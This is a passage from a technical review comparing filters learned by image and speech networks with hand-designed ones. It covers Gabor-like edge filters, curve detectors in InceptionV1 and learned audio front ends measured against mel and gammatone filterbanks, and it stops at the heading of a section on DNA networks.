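The filter with ψ = 0 responds to a bright line on a dark background, and the one with ψ = −90° responds to a rise in brightness from left to right. Summing the squared outputs over all positions largely removes this difference, because it discards phase.

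Engineers also call these filters oriented bandpass filters, because they pass stripes of roughly one direction and one width. A wider window covers more stripes, which makes the filter more selective for stripe width. Neuroscientists use the same formula to describe cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images.

*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) traces the resemblance to Gabor filters in modern networks back to AlexNet, the 2012 network whose first-layer filters detect edges and particular colours. The match is only partial, since the Gabor formula does not describe the colour-contrast filters that make up much of the rest of a typical first layer. In InceptionV1, even the Gabor-like filters are messy, possibly because the training signal was weak by the time it reached the early layers.

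Gabor-like filters also tend to come in pairs with opposite signs. After ReLU, one filter in each pair responds when the left side is darker and the other when the right side is darker. Some second-layer units in InceptionV1 add the two responses and so detect an edge whichever side is darker. The Gabor formula describes each filter but does not explain why the network has both.

### Two explanations for edge filters

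The usual explanation for edge filters is that photographs contain many contours, in every direction and at many scales. A filter that matches a short piece of contour detects something common and useful, so training produces many such filters. Neuroscientists have long explained the edge-sensitive cells of the visual cortex in the same way.

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that networks learn these filters because of convolution itself. They start from the fact that a wave keeps its form when it passes through any convolutional filter. For example, the filter [1, 2] turns the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 into −1, 1, −1, which is the same alternation multiplied by −1. But it turns 0, 0, 1, 0 into 0, 2, 1, which is not a multiple of the original. Waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution, meaning the inputs that it only multiplies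 by a constant.

A pure wave extends forever, while a filter covers only a few pixels. Multiplying the wave by a window confines it to a small region, and if the window is Gaussian, the result is a Gabor filter. Hadji and Wildes conclude that a convolutional network trained to represent its inputs well will learn such filters in every layer, whatever the inputs are.

The mathematics of eigenfunctions doesn't establish that conclusion, because it describes which inputs keep their form under any filter, not which filters training will produce. To connect the two, Hadji and Wildes say that windowed waves can represent any local input, but other sets of filters can too. For example, nine 3×3 filters, each with a single weight of 1 in a different place and zeros elsewhere, represent every 3×3 patch perfectly and contain no stripes.

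Their empirical evidence comes from AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, three networks trained on ImageNet. They fitted a version of the Gabor formula with a round window to every convolutional filter, adjusting the wave's frequency and direction and the window's width. In AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in later ones. For scale, they report that adding about 6% random noise to an exact filter produces an error of 0.04. The worst fits were to filters that were flat or had no visible structure.

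These fits are weaker evidence than their small errors suggest. Many of the deeper filters are 3×3, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can closely fit many sets of nine weights. The error is in absolute units, so it is small whenever the weights are small. Fitting the same formula to untrained filters would show how much of the agreement comes from training, but Hadji and Wildes did not include that comparison. Babaiee and colleagues examined filters from all layers of VGG and ResNet models and saw no structure in the ordinary convolutions beyond the early layers.

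Changing one of the proposed causes while keeping the other fixed would give better evidence, for example by training a network on images without contours. Hadji and Wildes cite 1986 work by Linsker in which a layered network with local connections developed oriented filters from random noise. That network used Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, rather than the error-driven training of modern networks.

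In the opposite experiment, Olshausen and Field (1996) learned filters from photographs without convolution. They used sparse coding, a method that reconstructs separate image patches from a few learned components. The components resembled the filters of cells in the visual cortex. Oriented filters can therefore arise without contours in the data, and they can also arise without convolution, at least under these older learning methods.

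For modern networks, a clearer test would be to train them on images whose edges run in only two directions. If image content is the main cause, the learned filters should mostly have those two orientations. If convolution is the main cause, they should cover all orientations, as they do after training on photographs. The test would also need a comparison with untrained filters from the same network, since even random filters can favour stripes.

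### Clusters in depthwise kernels

Filters in deep layers are easier to interpret in some newer networks that use depthwise convolutions. In an ordinary convolution, each filter has a separate grid of weights, or kernel, for each input channel, and adds up the results. A channel is the set of outputs from one filter in the previous layer. A depthwise convolution also applies a kernel to each channel but keeps the results separate, and a 1×1 layer then mixes them. The kernels therefore contain only spatial patterns, which may be why those patterns are clearer.

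Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million 5×5 depthwise kernels and more than a million 7×7 ones from networks trained on ImageNet. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to encode each kernel as a single number between 0 and 1. They then decoded 500 evenly spaced numbers to get a spectrum of typical kernels, which they divided into classes by eye.

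The most common classes looked like a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one, which gives a bright centre with a dark surround or the reverse. This is a standard model of cells in the retina. Other classes looked like its first derivative, which detects edges, or, less often, its second derivative. These patterns appeared in every layer, including the deepest.

| Network (7×7 kernels) | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels classified |
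|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| HorNet tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2 huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |

A 7×7 kernel counted as classified if its cosine dissimilarity from the nearest decoded pattern was below 0.3. If dissimilarity is defined in the usual way, as one minus the cosine, a kernel could pass with a correlation just above 0.7, where the pattern accounts for only about half the variation in the weights (0.7² = 0.49). Random kernels would still very rarely pass, because two random 7×7 kernels typically have a correlation of about 0.14. So the regularity is real, but many individual kernels may match their class only roughly.

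The percentages measure agreement with patterns that the autoencoder extracted from the kernels themselves, not with a hand-designed formula. The researchers judged by eye that those patterns resemble differences of Gaussians. One large class of kernels, shaped like a cross, matches no established design. In ConvNeXtV2, these kernels become more common with depth until they dominate the last layer. A sum of a horizontal and a vertical Gaussian approximates the shape, but the learned crosses are stronger in the centre.

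Babaiee and colleagues suggest that kernels become more regular as models improve. Their figures are mixed, since the huge ConvNeXtV2 is more accurate than the tiny one but has a smaller share of classified kernels.

The clusters also bear on the two explanations for edge filters. Centre-surround kernels have no orientation, so their prevalence counts against Hadji and Wildes's prediction that oriented filters should appear throughout every convolutional network. But architecture clearly matters, because the mix of classes differed between network designs and changed little across model sizes or between a smaller and a larger version of ImageNet. In 5×5 networks, an odd square-shaped kernel appeared in only one or two layers, and it reappeared in the same layers when the researchers retrained one network from two different random starts. Since all the training images were photographs, these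 results cannot show how much the image content contributed.

### Networks with hand-picked filters

If edge-like kernels are so common, a network might be able to use fixed ones instead of training its spatial filters. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) tested this in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters* by replacing every convolution larger than 1×1 in ResNet18. In the resulting network, PFNet18, each channel passes through one of 16 fixed 3×3 edge kernels and a ReLU, and a trained 1×1 layer then mixes the results. PFNet18 has 1.46 million trainable weights, compared with 11.23 million in ResNet18.

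The weights of each fixed kernel sum to zero, so constant brightness produces no output. Some of the 16 kernels are sign-flipped copies of others, and only eight are linearly independent, which is the most possible for 3×3 kernels that sum to zero. Mixtures of the 16 could therefore form any such kernel if every channel passed through all of them and no ReLU intervened. In PFNet18, only the three colour channels of the input image pass through all 16. Later channels pass through one kernel each, which is much more restrictive.

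Linse and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on six datasets, with five random starts each:

| Dataset | PFNet18 (fixed edge kernels) | ResNet18 (learned filters) |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 53.0% | 58.5% |

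The fixed kernels did best on datasets with few training images. Caltech-101 had 20 per class and Flowers102 had 2,040 in all, while CIFAR-10, where learned filters did better, has 50,000. The birds dataset is an exception, since learned filters did better with only about 6,000 images. Linse and colleagues left ImageNet to future work, so the results do not show whether hand-picked kernels can compete on a large dataset.

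Further experiments on Flowers102 separated the effect of the kernels from that of the rest of the design:

| Variant of PFNet18 | Accuracy on Flowers102 |
|---|---|
| Edge kernels, fixed | 80.7% |
| Edge kernels at the start, then trained | 80.1% |
| Random kernels at the start, then trained | 74.5% |
| Random kernels, fixed | 74.0% |

Choosing edge kernels improved the result by more than six percentage points. Training did not close this gap when the kernels started out random, and it brought no further gain when they started out as edge detectors. Any edge detectors among the second variant's trained kernels would therefore probably be left over from initialisation.

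Fixed random kernels did about as well as ResNet18, in line with Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that trained mixing layers can make up for random filters. PFNet18's advantage over ResNet18 also depended on something unrelated to edges: it blurs the signal before three steps that skip every second position. Without that blur, PFNet18's accuracy on Flowers102 fell to 72.4%, slightly below ResNet18's. Adding the same blur to ResNet18 raised its accuracy by only one point, to 74.4%.

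These experiments show that hand-picked filters are enough for some tasks, but they do not show that ResNet18's own filters are edge detectors, because PFNet18's mixing layers adapted to the fixed kernels. *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex do not need to be learned* describes a related network that trains only the combinations of fixed wavelet filters, which are local waves much like Gabor filters. This network explained the human visual cortex's responses to natural scenes about as well as a conventionally trained network did.

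### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

A team at OpenAI spent several years studying individual units in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a group of units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. The team's most detailed study covers ten of these units in one layer, each of which responds most strongly to curves facing a different way. The training labels were object categories such as dog breeds, so training did not directly reward curve detection.

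The researchers compared the units with the idea of a curve, which is precise enough to draw. They did not run a detailed comparison with the curve-detection algorithms of classical computer vision. They rendered artificial curves of varying orientation and radius and recorded each unit's activation. Some of these simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on ordinary images. When they rotated a photograph that strongly activated one unit, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose.

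Other drawings tested whether the units responded to any shape with the right orientation. Straight edges and sharp corners produced weaker responses, and gradually rounding a corner made the response steadily stronger. Colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations.

Drawings cannot show how a unit responds to photographs, so a member of the team labelled more than 800 ImageNet images by hand for one unit, without seeing its activations. He took a fixed number of images from each band of activation strength and sorted them into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred direction. Almost all of the strongest activations came from curves, and curves facing the wrong way tended to produce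 negative values before ReLU.

The unit is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the labeller could see no curve in many of the weakly activating images. Strong activations are so rare that simply counting active cases would make the unit look like a poor curve detector. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size. Suppose a unit outputs 500 at 10 positions and 30 at 100 positions. The strong outputs are only 9% of the active cases but contribute 5,000 of the 8,000 total, or 62.5%.

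By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the unit's expected activation. The researchers considered this consistent with a true curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. To support this explanation, they made pictures of what had driven the unit in each image, and many showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. But the method draws whatever excites the contributing units in the previous layer, and some of those units detect curves, so the pictures might show curves even when the images contain none. The 55% also comes from one unit and one labeller, who knew what the unit was supposed to detect.

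The curve units have another property that the word "curve" does not cover. They respond more strongly when small lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team found this "combing" in other networks too, including ones trained on pictures of places. The researchers suggested several causes:

- Many curves in photographs have such lines, as in wheel spokes or the marks around a clock face.
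- The response might help with detecting fur.
- The lines might increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings.
- Combing might be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector.

None of these was a clear favourite. A programmer writing a curve detector would have no reason to include combing, so the label "curve detector" describes the unit's main behaviour but leaves out combing.

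Olah and colleagues also found features in InceptionV1 that they had not expected and would have missed if they had searched only for known designs. They describe units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which probably help find the boundary of an object against a blurred background.

### Writing the curve circuit by hand

The tests so far compare responses. The team also examined how the weights produce those responses, and then tried to write equivalent weights from scratch. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, report the result. The work involved four steps:

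1. The researchers identified what the units in each earlier layer respond to. Gabor-like filters feed units that detect lines and tiny curves, and those feed early curve detectors. The full curve detectors combine the early ones with line detectors.
2. They read the weights between units whose roles they had identified. An early and a full curve detector with the same orientation are connected by a 5×5 grid of weights, and the positive weights in that grid lie along an arc. The full detector's activation therefore rises when early detectors find short pieces of curve at the right places along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights.
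3. They wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights of an empty network according to this plan. Each family of units consists of rotated copies of one pattern, so a short program could set about 50,000 weights. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls this a clean-room reimplementation, meaning that the new weights were not copied from the original. It covered hundreds of units over five layers.
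4. They presented the same artificial curves to the handwritten and learned units and compared the activations. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handwritten units approximated the learned ones.

The second step extends weight comparison beyond the first layer. The 5×5 grid can be interpreted only because the researchers had already worked out what the units it connects respond to.

This reconstruction is stronger evidence than a visual resemblance because it could easily have failed. A person can call an arc-shaped set of weights a curve detector without knowing whether such weights would detect curves. Running the handwritten network tests whether the description includes everything needed to detect them. The learned units respond in a distinctive pattern as a curve's radius and orientation vary, and a mistaken account of the wiring would be unlikely to reproduce that pattern.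 In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls being able to write the weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems".

However, the comparison used artificial curves, and the handwritten network was less robust than InceptionV1 to colour and texture. The two networks can therefore respond similarly to clean drawings but differently to photographs, the images InceptionV1 works with. The original circuit also contains many small weights whose role the team could not explain, and some may matter for photographs.

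Different weights could have produced the same responses, but InceptionV1's own weights have the arc-shaped arrangement. A full replacement test would put the handwritten units into InceptionV1 and measure how well it still classifies images. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes the questions of how much performance handwritten curve detectors can recover and whether they can handle colour.

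*From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* describes a hand-designed model of human shape perception that, like the learned circuit, builds curve detectors from shorter oriented pieces. The model is based on "arclets", each made of three Gabor filters placed along a circular arc. It is more systematic than the learned circuit, with six sizes of arclet and 13 levels of curvature at each size, including zero.

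### Follow-up work since 2024

The ten curve units do not cover all orientations evenly. The original team noticed gaps, and found that "double curve" units, which respond to two orientations, partly filled them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for detectors that are spread over several units and so cannot be found by examining each unit alone. She trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

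Some of the directions closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no unit did. Gorton tested the directions on the same kind of artificial curves, so the old and new detectors can be compared directly. The complete set is closer to an engineer's design, with detectors at regular angles, than the individual units had suggested.

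Gorton also examined one of the double curve units. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: a detector for each of the two curves, and a remaining double detector. When she increased the penalty that pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, the double detector weakened and the single ones strengthened. This fits the idea that the unit combines two separate features, but it also shows that how the unit splits depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, and it does not test whether InceptionV1's later layers use the new detectors.

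*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a circuit similar to InceptionV1's in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them instead of sliding filters over the image in every layer. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which combines with more line detectors to form a detector for the upper half of a curve. Since this network relies far less on convolution than InceptionV1, the result is some evidence that the images themselves help produce such features. However, it is a single example and does not show how similarly the two networks' detectors respond.

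Writing weights by hand has been harder when nobody has first studied a trained network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which Astra, a large language model, had to write all the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to the images or the ability to run code. Astra's designs used a first layer to detect strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and a second layer to compare their outputs with several drawn versions of each digit.

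These networks classified about 49% of digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing and 96.7% for a trained network of the same structure. When the task was to recognise rotated digits, Astra's networks did as well as on upright ones, so Astra had adapted the design to the task. Features based on general knowledge of digits were therefore useful but far from sufficient. Unlike the researchers who wrote the curve circuit by hand, Astra could not study a trained network before writing any weights.

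## Speech and audio networks: learned filters and the mel scale

Sound filters are easier than image filters to compare with a human design. Centre frequency and bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies a filter lets through) describe most of what a typical sound filter does. The mel filter bank, the standard hand-designed first processing stage for speech, fixes both for every filter, so a researcher can plot a trained network's filters against the mel filters and see where they differ. Several studies have found a close match, but in many of them training started from the mel filters.

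### The mel filter bank

The mel scale converts frequency into perceived pitch. A common formula is

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

where f is the frequency in hertz and m is the pitch in mels. A tone of 1,000 Hz comes out at 2595 × log₁₀(2.43), or about 1,000 mels, and a tone of 4,000 Hz at 2595 × log₁₀(6.71), or about 2,146 mels. Four times the frequency is only about twice the pitch.

*Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual settings. There are 40 filters, with centres equally spaced in mels from 64 to 8,000 Hz. Neighbouring centres are about 100 Hz apart near 1,000 Hz and just under 300 Hz near 4,000 Hz. As outlined earlier, the computation consists of a Fourier transform, squaring, triangular bands and a logarithm. A program repeats it every 10 milliseconds on a 25-millisecond slice of sound, using a smooth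 window to fade out the ends, so each band's energy is an average over that slice.

There is more than one mel scale. The formula above is the one used by HTK, a speech toolkit, while Slaney's version is linear up to 1,000 Hz and logarithmic above that. *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (2026) uses Slaney's version by default and tests HTK's as a variation. A small mismatch between learned filters and one version of the mel scale may therefore be no larger than the difference between two human-designed versions.

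Some researchers compare learned filters with gammatone filters instead of mel filters. Gammatone filters model the ear's response to a click as a tone that rises quickly and dies away slowly. *Exploring Filterbank Learning for Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and Jensen, 2020) gives their standard bandwidth in hertz as 24.7 + 0.108f, where f is the centre frequency. This is 133 Hz at a centre frequency of 1,000 Hz and 457 Hz at 4,000 Hz. Gammatone filters have the same general layout as mel filters.

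### A trainable version of each step

Zeghidour and colleagues rebuilt the mel computation from layers that a network can train. Their version filters the waveform directly and averages afterwards:

M(t, n) ≈ ( |x ∗ φₙ|² ∗ |h|² )(t)

Here x is the waveform, φₙ is the nth filter, h is the 25-millisecond window, and ∗ is convolution. The approximation works when the filter is shorter than the window. For sound recorded at 16,000 samples per second, the steps correspond as follows:

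| Step | Mel filter bank | Trainable layers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the frequencies | Fourier transform, then triangular bands | 40 pairs of filters, each 400 samples long |
| Measure energy | Square the size of each wave | Square and add the two outputs of each pair |
| Average over time | One 25 ms slice every 10 ms | A 400-sample smoothing window that moves 160 samples at a time |
| Compress | Logarithm | Logarithm, after adding 1 |

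The two filters in a pair start as one-dimensional Gabor filters whose waves are a quarter-cycle apart, so the sum of their squared outputs is independent of phase, as it is in the Fourier version. A narrower band requires a longer window. The window's standard deviation is about 3.7 milliseconds for a band 100 Hz wide and about 1.2 milliseconds for one 300 Hz wide.

These layers have 80 × 400 = 32,000 trainable filter weights. LEAF, a later design from some of the same researchers, trains only a centre frequency and a bandwidth for each filter, or 80 numbers for 40 filters. A LEAF filter is always a smooth band around one frequency, so only the positions and widths of the bands can provide evidence of learning. Zhang and colleagues tested a newer kind of front end in which a small network resets the bandwidths for each slice of sound, so the filters have no single trained bandwidth to compare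 with the mel scale.

### Matches from a designed start

Two networks from 2015 are early examples of learned filters with auditory-like frequency spacing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the filters in both networks started as gammatone filters, so this spacing was there before training. *Speech acoustic modeling from raw multichannel waveforms* reports that the first layer of one network "naturally learns" filters with such spacing. In *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015) trained the other network on over 2,000 hours of speech and matched the accuracy of mel features. Using both kinds of feature together gave a 3% relative reduction in word errors.

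Zeghidour and colleagues started their filters on the mel scale. They tested them on TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences with every phone (speech sound) labelled:

| Front end | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mel features | 20.6% |
| Trainable layers, held at their mel-like start | 21.8% |
| Filters trained, averaging window held fixed | 20.3% |
| Filters and averaging window both trained | 20.6% |

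Training the filters improved the result by 1.5 percentage points over keeping them fixed, but by only 0.3 points over ordinary mel features. With a deeper network, the trained filters and the mel features gave the same result, 18.1%.

During training, the filters' centre frequencies mostly kept their mel spacing, while their bandwidths became more varied. Some filters also became asymmetric, with a sharp attack and a slow decay, like filters measured in human and animal hearing. This asymmetry is better evidence of learning than the mel spacing, because the Gabor filters started out mel-spaced and symmetrical.

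### The same filter bank from four starts

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte measured how much the start matters in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*. They trained a LEAF-type bank of 40 filters from four initialisations:

- mel spacing
- Bark spacing, which follows another scale of human hearing
- linear spacing, with equal steps and equal bandwidths
- random centre frequencies, with each filter wide enough to reach its neighbours

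One task was to detect speech in noisy TIMIT recordings, and the other was to identify 397 species of bird. Most speech energy lies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, and birdsong runs from about 800 to 8,000 Hz. If training fits the filters to the task, filter banks trained on the same task from different starting points should end up similar, and those trained on speech should end up different from those trained on birdsong.

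To measure movement, the researchers treated each filter's frequency response as a probability distribution and computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the response before training, P, and after, Q:

D(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(A‖B) is the sum of A · log₂(A/B) over all frequencies. The distance is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap. Suppose a narrow filter spreads its response over three frequency steps as 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Moving it up by one step gives a distance of 0.56. The same shift gives a distance of only 0.39 for a wider filter with a response of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 (each divided by 9). The measure therefore exaggerates the movement of narrow filters, which are the low-frequency filters on the mel scale.

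The table gives the average distance moved, and the performance with fixed filters and with trained filters. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases the system finds.

| Start | Speech: distance | Speech: F1, fixed → trained | Birds: distance | Birds: accuracy, fixed → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.841 → 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6% → 73.4% |
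| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 → 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4% → 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 → 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8% → 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1% → 71.5% |

The filters barely moved during training on speech. They moved more on birdsong, but each bank mostly kept its initial layout, except the random bank, which drifted towards linear spacing. Someone who had trained only the mel-initialized bank could have concluded that the mel scale suits the network best. The linear-initialized bank would have supported the same conclusion about linear spacing, and it scored best on both tasks.

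The lack of movement could mean that many filter banks are about equally good, so training gains little by moving them, or that better banks exist but training fails to reach them. The speech results fit both explanations. The mel, Bark and linear banks finished within 0.004 of one another, which suggests that the choice among them hardly matters. But the random bank finished about 0.05 lower, and training did not bring it to any of the better solutions. Anderson and colleagues blame the training method, arguing that if it worked as intended, all the initial banks would reach similar performance. However, they used the same random draw throughout, and another might have done better.

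Training the front end was not essential for detecting speech either. Ordinary mel features reached an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.858 for the best trainable filter bank.

### Phone recognition and keyword spotting

Zeghidour and colleagues also tried a random start in their phone-recognition experiments, and the error rate rose from about 20% to 31.7%. In that run, both the filters and the averaging window started from random weights, so the increase isn't clear evidence that speech recognition needs mel-like filters.

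The same group separated the two causes a year later. Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform*, kept the averaging window fixed, added a step that normalises each channel, and trained on read newspaper text. They used the paired filters described above and a simpler gammatone-style design with single filters and a ReLU:

| Trainable front end | Word error rate, designed start | Word error rate, random start |
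|---|---|---|
| Gammatone-style | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Paired filters | 6.1% | 5.7% |

Ordinary mel features gave an error rate of 6.6%. Starting from random filters no longer hurt performance, so the earlier failure was not evidence for the mel scale. The comparison covers only error rates, so it does not show whether the randomly started filters ended up with mel-like spacing.

López-Espejo and colleagues examined accuracy and filter shape in keyword spotting, where a network detects ten words such as "yes" and "stop". They repeated each experiment ten times. Ordinary mel features reached 95.64% accuracy, and a filterbank with learned band weights, initialized on the mel scale, reached 95.73%. The difference is well within the margin of error.

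They also trained gammachirp filters, a lopsided variant of the gammatone, from mel and linear starts. Accuracy was 95.12% from the mel start and 95.19% from the linear one, but the trained centre frequencies and bandwidths were quite different. In two more runs, they randomised the starting values of three numbers that set the shape of the filters, but still started the centre frequencies on the mel or linear scale. Accuracy was 94.68% and 94.93%, again with no statistically significant difference.

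Another experiment helps explain why such different filter banks do equally well. The researchers deleted the seven mel channels between roughly 1,600 and 2,600 Hz, a range important for human understanding of speech, and accuracy hardly changed. If a network can do without those channels, their exact position matters little for the task.

López-Espejo and colleagues also point to a practical reason why filters may not move during training. Centre frequencies in hertz run into the thousands, while most network weights are small, so training steps that suit the weights are tiny relative to the frequencies. When they rescaled the frequencies to avoid this problem, the learned filters still depended on how they were initialized.

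### Random starts as a control

The filters move so little during training that a match with the mel scale is weak evidence of learning if they started there. Starting there remains common. For example, in *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet*, Maciejko (2026) started a LEAF-type front end on the mel scale and trained it to detect faked speech.

A proper control would be to train the same filter bank from several random initialisations and from a design unlike the mel scale, such as linear spacing, and then measure how far each trained bank is from its own initialisation and from the mel scale. If all the banks move towards mel spacing, that is good evidence that training favours it.

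Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023) ran part of this control with unconstrained filters in *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*. They trained speech recognisers on 960 hours of audiobooks. One front end had 150 filters, each 160 samples long, with random starting weights. Most became band-pass filters spaced much like gammatone filters, with wider bands at higher centre frequencies. On the harder test set, this front end gave a word error rate of 7.6%, compared with 7.2% for mel features.

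The researchers judged the resemblance from plots of the filters sorted by peak frequency. Sorting makes any set of filters form a rising line, so the evidence is the line's bend and the bandwidths that grow with frequency. Untrained random filters should have peaks spread evenly across frequencies and no clear bands, so both properties probably came from training.

Some of the filters had no clear band even after training. To find out whether the network used them, the researchers set filters to zero without retraining. The network relied most on the selective filters, which resembled the human design. Removing just five of the most selective ones clearly increased word errors, while removing the 20 least selective had almost no effect.

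In the same study, researchers trained the front end of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, on the same task. It did about as well, with 7.5% word errors, but its first-layer filters had roughly linear spacing and much wider bands. The length of the filters may explain the difference. At only 10 samples, or 0.6 milliseconds, they are shorter than one cycle of any tone below 1,600 Hz, so they cannot separate low frequencies finely, regardless of the task. When the researchers played pure tones through the whole front end, the spacing was less linear than in the first layer alone.

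The front end with 150 filters has a structure modelled on gammatone processing, which might have encouraged the match. Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, removed most of that structure, leaving a first filter layer followed by ordinary 3×3 convolutions and ReLUs. Randomly initialized filters again came to resemble gammatones, but this time filters with similar frequencies were grouped next to each other, probably because a 3×3 convolution combines only adjacent channels.

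On the harder test set, randomly initialized filters, trained gammatone filters, fixed gammatone filters and a plain Fourier transform all had a word error rate of 5.9%. Ordinary mel features did slightly better, at 5.6%. The resemblance therefore gave no advantage in accuracy, and error rates would not have revealed it.

Overfitting may account for part of the remaining gap between learned front ends and mel features. In *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognizers on 311 hours of telephone speech. The word error rate was 12.4% with a randomly initialized learned front end and 11.5% with mel features. After the researchers varied the tempo of the training recordings and masked parts of their spectra, the rates were 11.3% for the learned front end and 11.2% for the best mel system.

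Two systems can score similarly while using different information. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) compared a network with trainable filters to a hand-designed method that matches the steady tones of a ship's machinery. The network ranked the right ship first in 25% of cases and the tone matcher in 26%. But their scores for the correct ship had a correlation of only 0.55, and combining the two methods put the right ship first in 35% of cases. This gain only just reached statistical significance on 96 test recordings, but it suggests the two methods relied partly on different cues.

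### Mel features inside self-supervised models

Many current speech models begin with self-supervised training, in which they learn from unlabelled audio, for example by filling in hidden stretches of a recording. Researchers have compared the activations of these models directly with mel features, which avoids the difficulty of interpreting individual filters.

*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) used canonical correlation analysis to compare layers of wav2vec 2.0 with mel features. This method finds the weighted sum of a layer's activations and the weighted sum of the mel features that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones and averages the correlations. In the large versions of the model, the average correlation was above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer through the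 second transformer layer. The first-layer filters look unlike mel filters, but later layers carry much of the same information as mel features.

A method that fits weighted sums of activations might find a match in any network if it has enough activations to combine. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, therefore included models with random weights alongside 11 trained ones. They computed the scores on recordings not used to fit the weighted sums. In every trained model, the last convolutional layers or the first transformer layers correlated highly with mel features. In the random models, the score varied across the convolutional layers, probably because convolution itself resembles mel filtering. But it stayed as low as the trained models' lowest scores, so most of the match comes from training.

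Other researchers have replaced the convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT, with a small unit that takes mel features as input. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) cites these modified models, which perform about as well as the originals. Mel features therefore contain enough information for these models, although the later layers may have adapted to the new input.

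Some recent models have no separate audio front end. Gemma-4-12B, a language model that also accepts sound, cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and passes each through a single linear layer. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer. Their targets included pitch and energy, which are standard hand-designed measurements of speech, but they did not test for mel features.

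At the output of the linear layer, the probe for pitch explained none of the variation. It explained 93% by the fourth of the model's 48 layers, and the probe for energy explained 94% by the fifth. A weighted sum of the linear layer's outputs cannot track pitch or energy, because flipping the sign of a waveform flips the sign of those outputs but leaves the waveform's pitch and energy unchanged. The model needs a nonlinear step first, as the mel filter bank needs squaring. Probes trained on shuffled labels failed, so the result is not an artefact of the probes. Rahul and colleagues did not test whether the model uses pitch or energy in its answers.

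Pitch may also be readable very early in training. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) reports results from probing HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at successive stages of training. The probes could read pitch in the earliest saved versions, but could identify speech sounds only after more training. Finding pitch in a fully trained model is therefore weak evidence of what the later training contributed.

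## DNA networks: learned filters and known binding motifs

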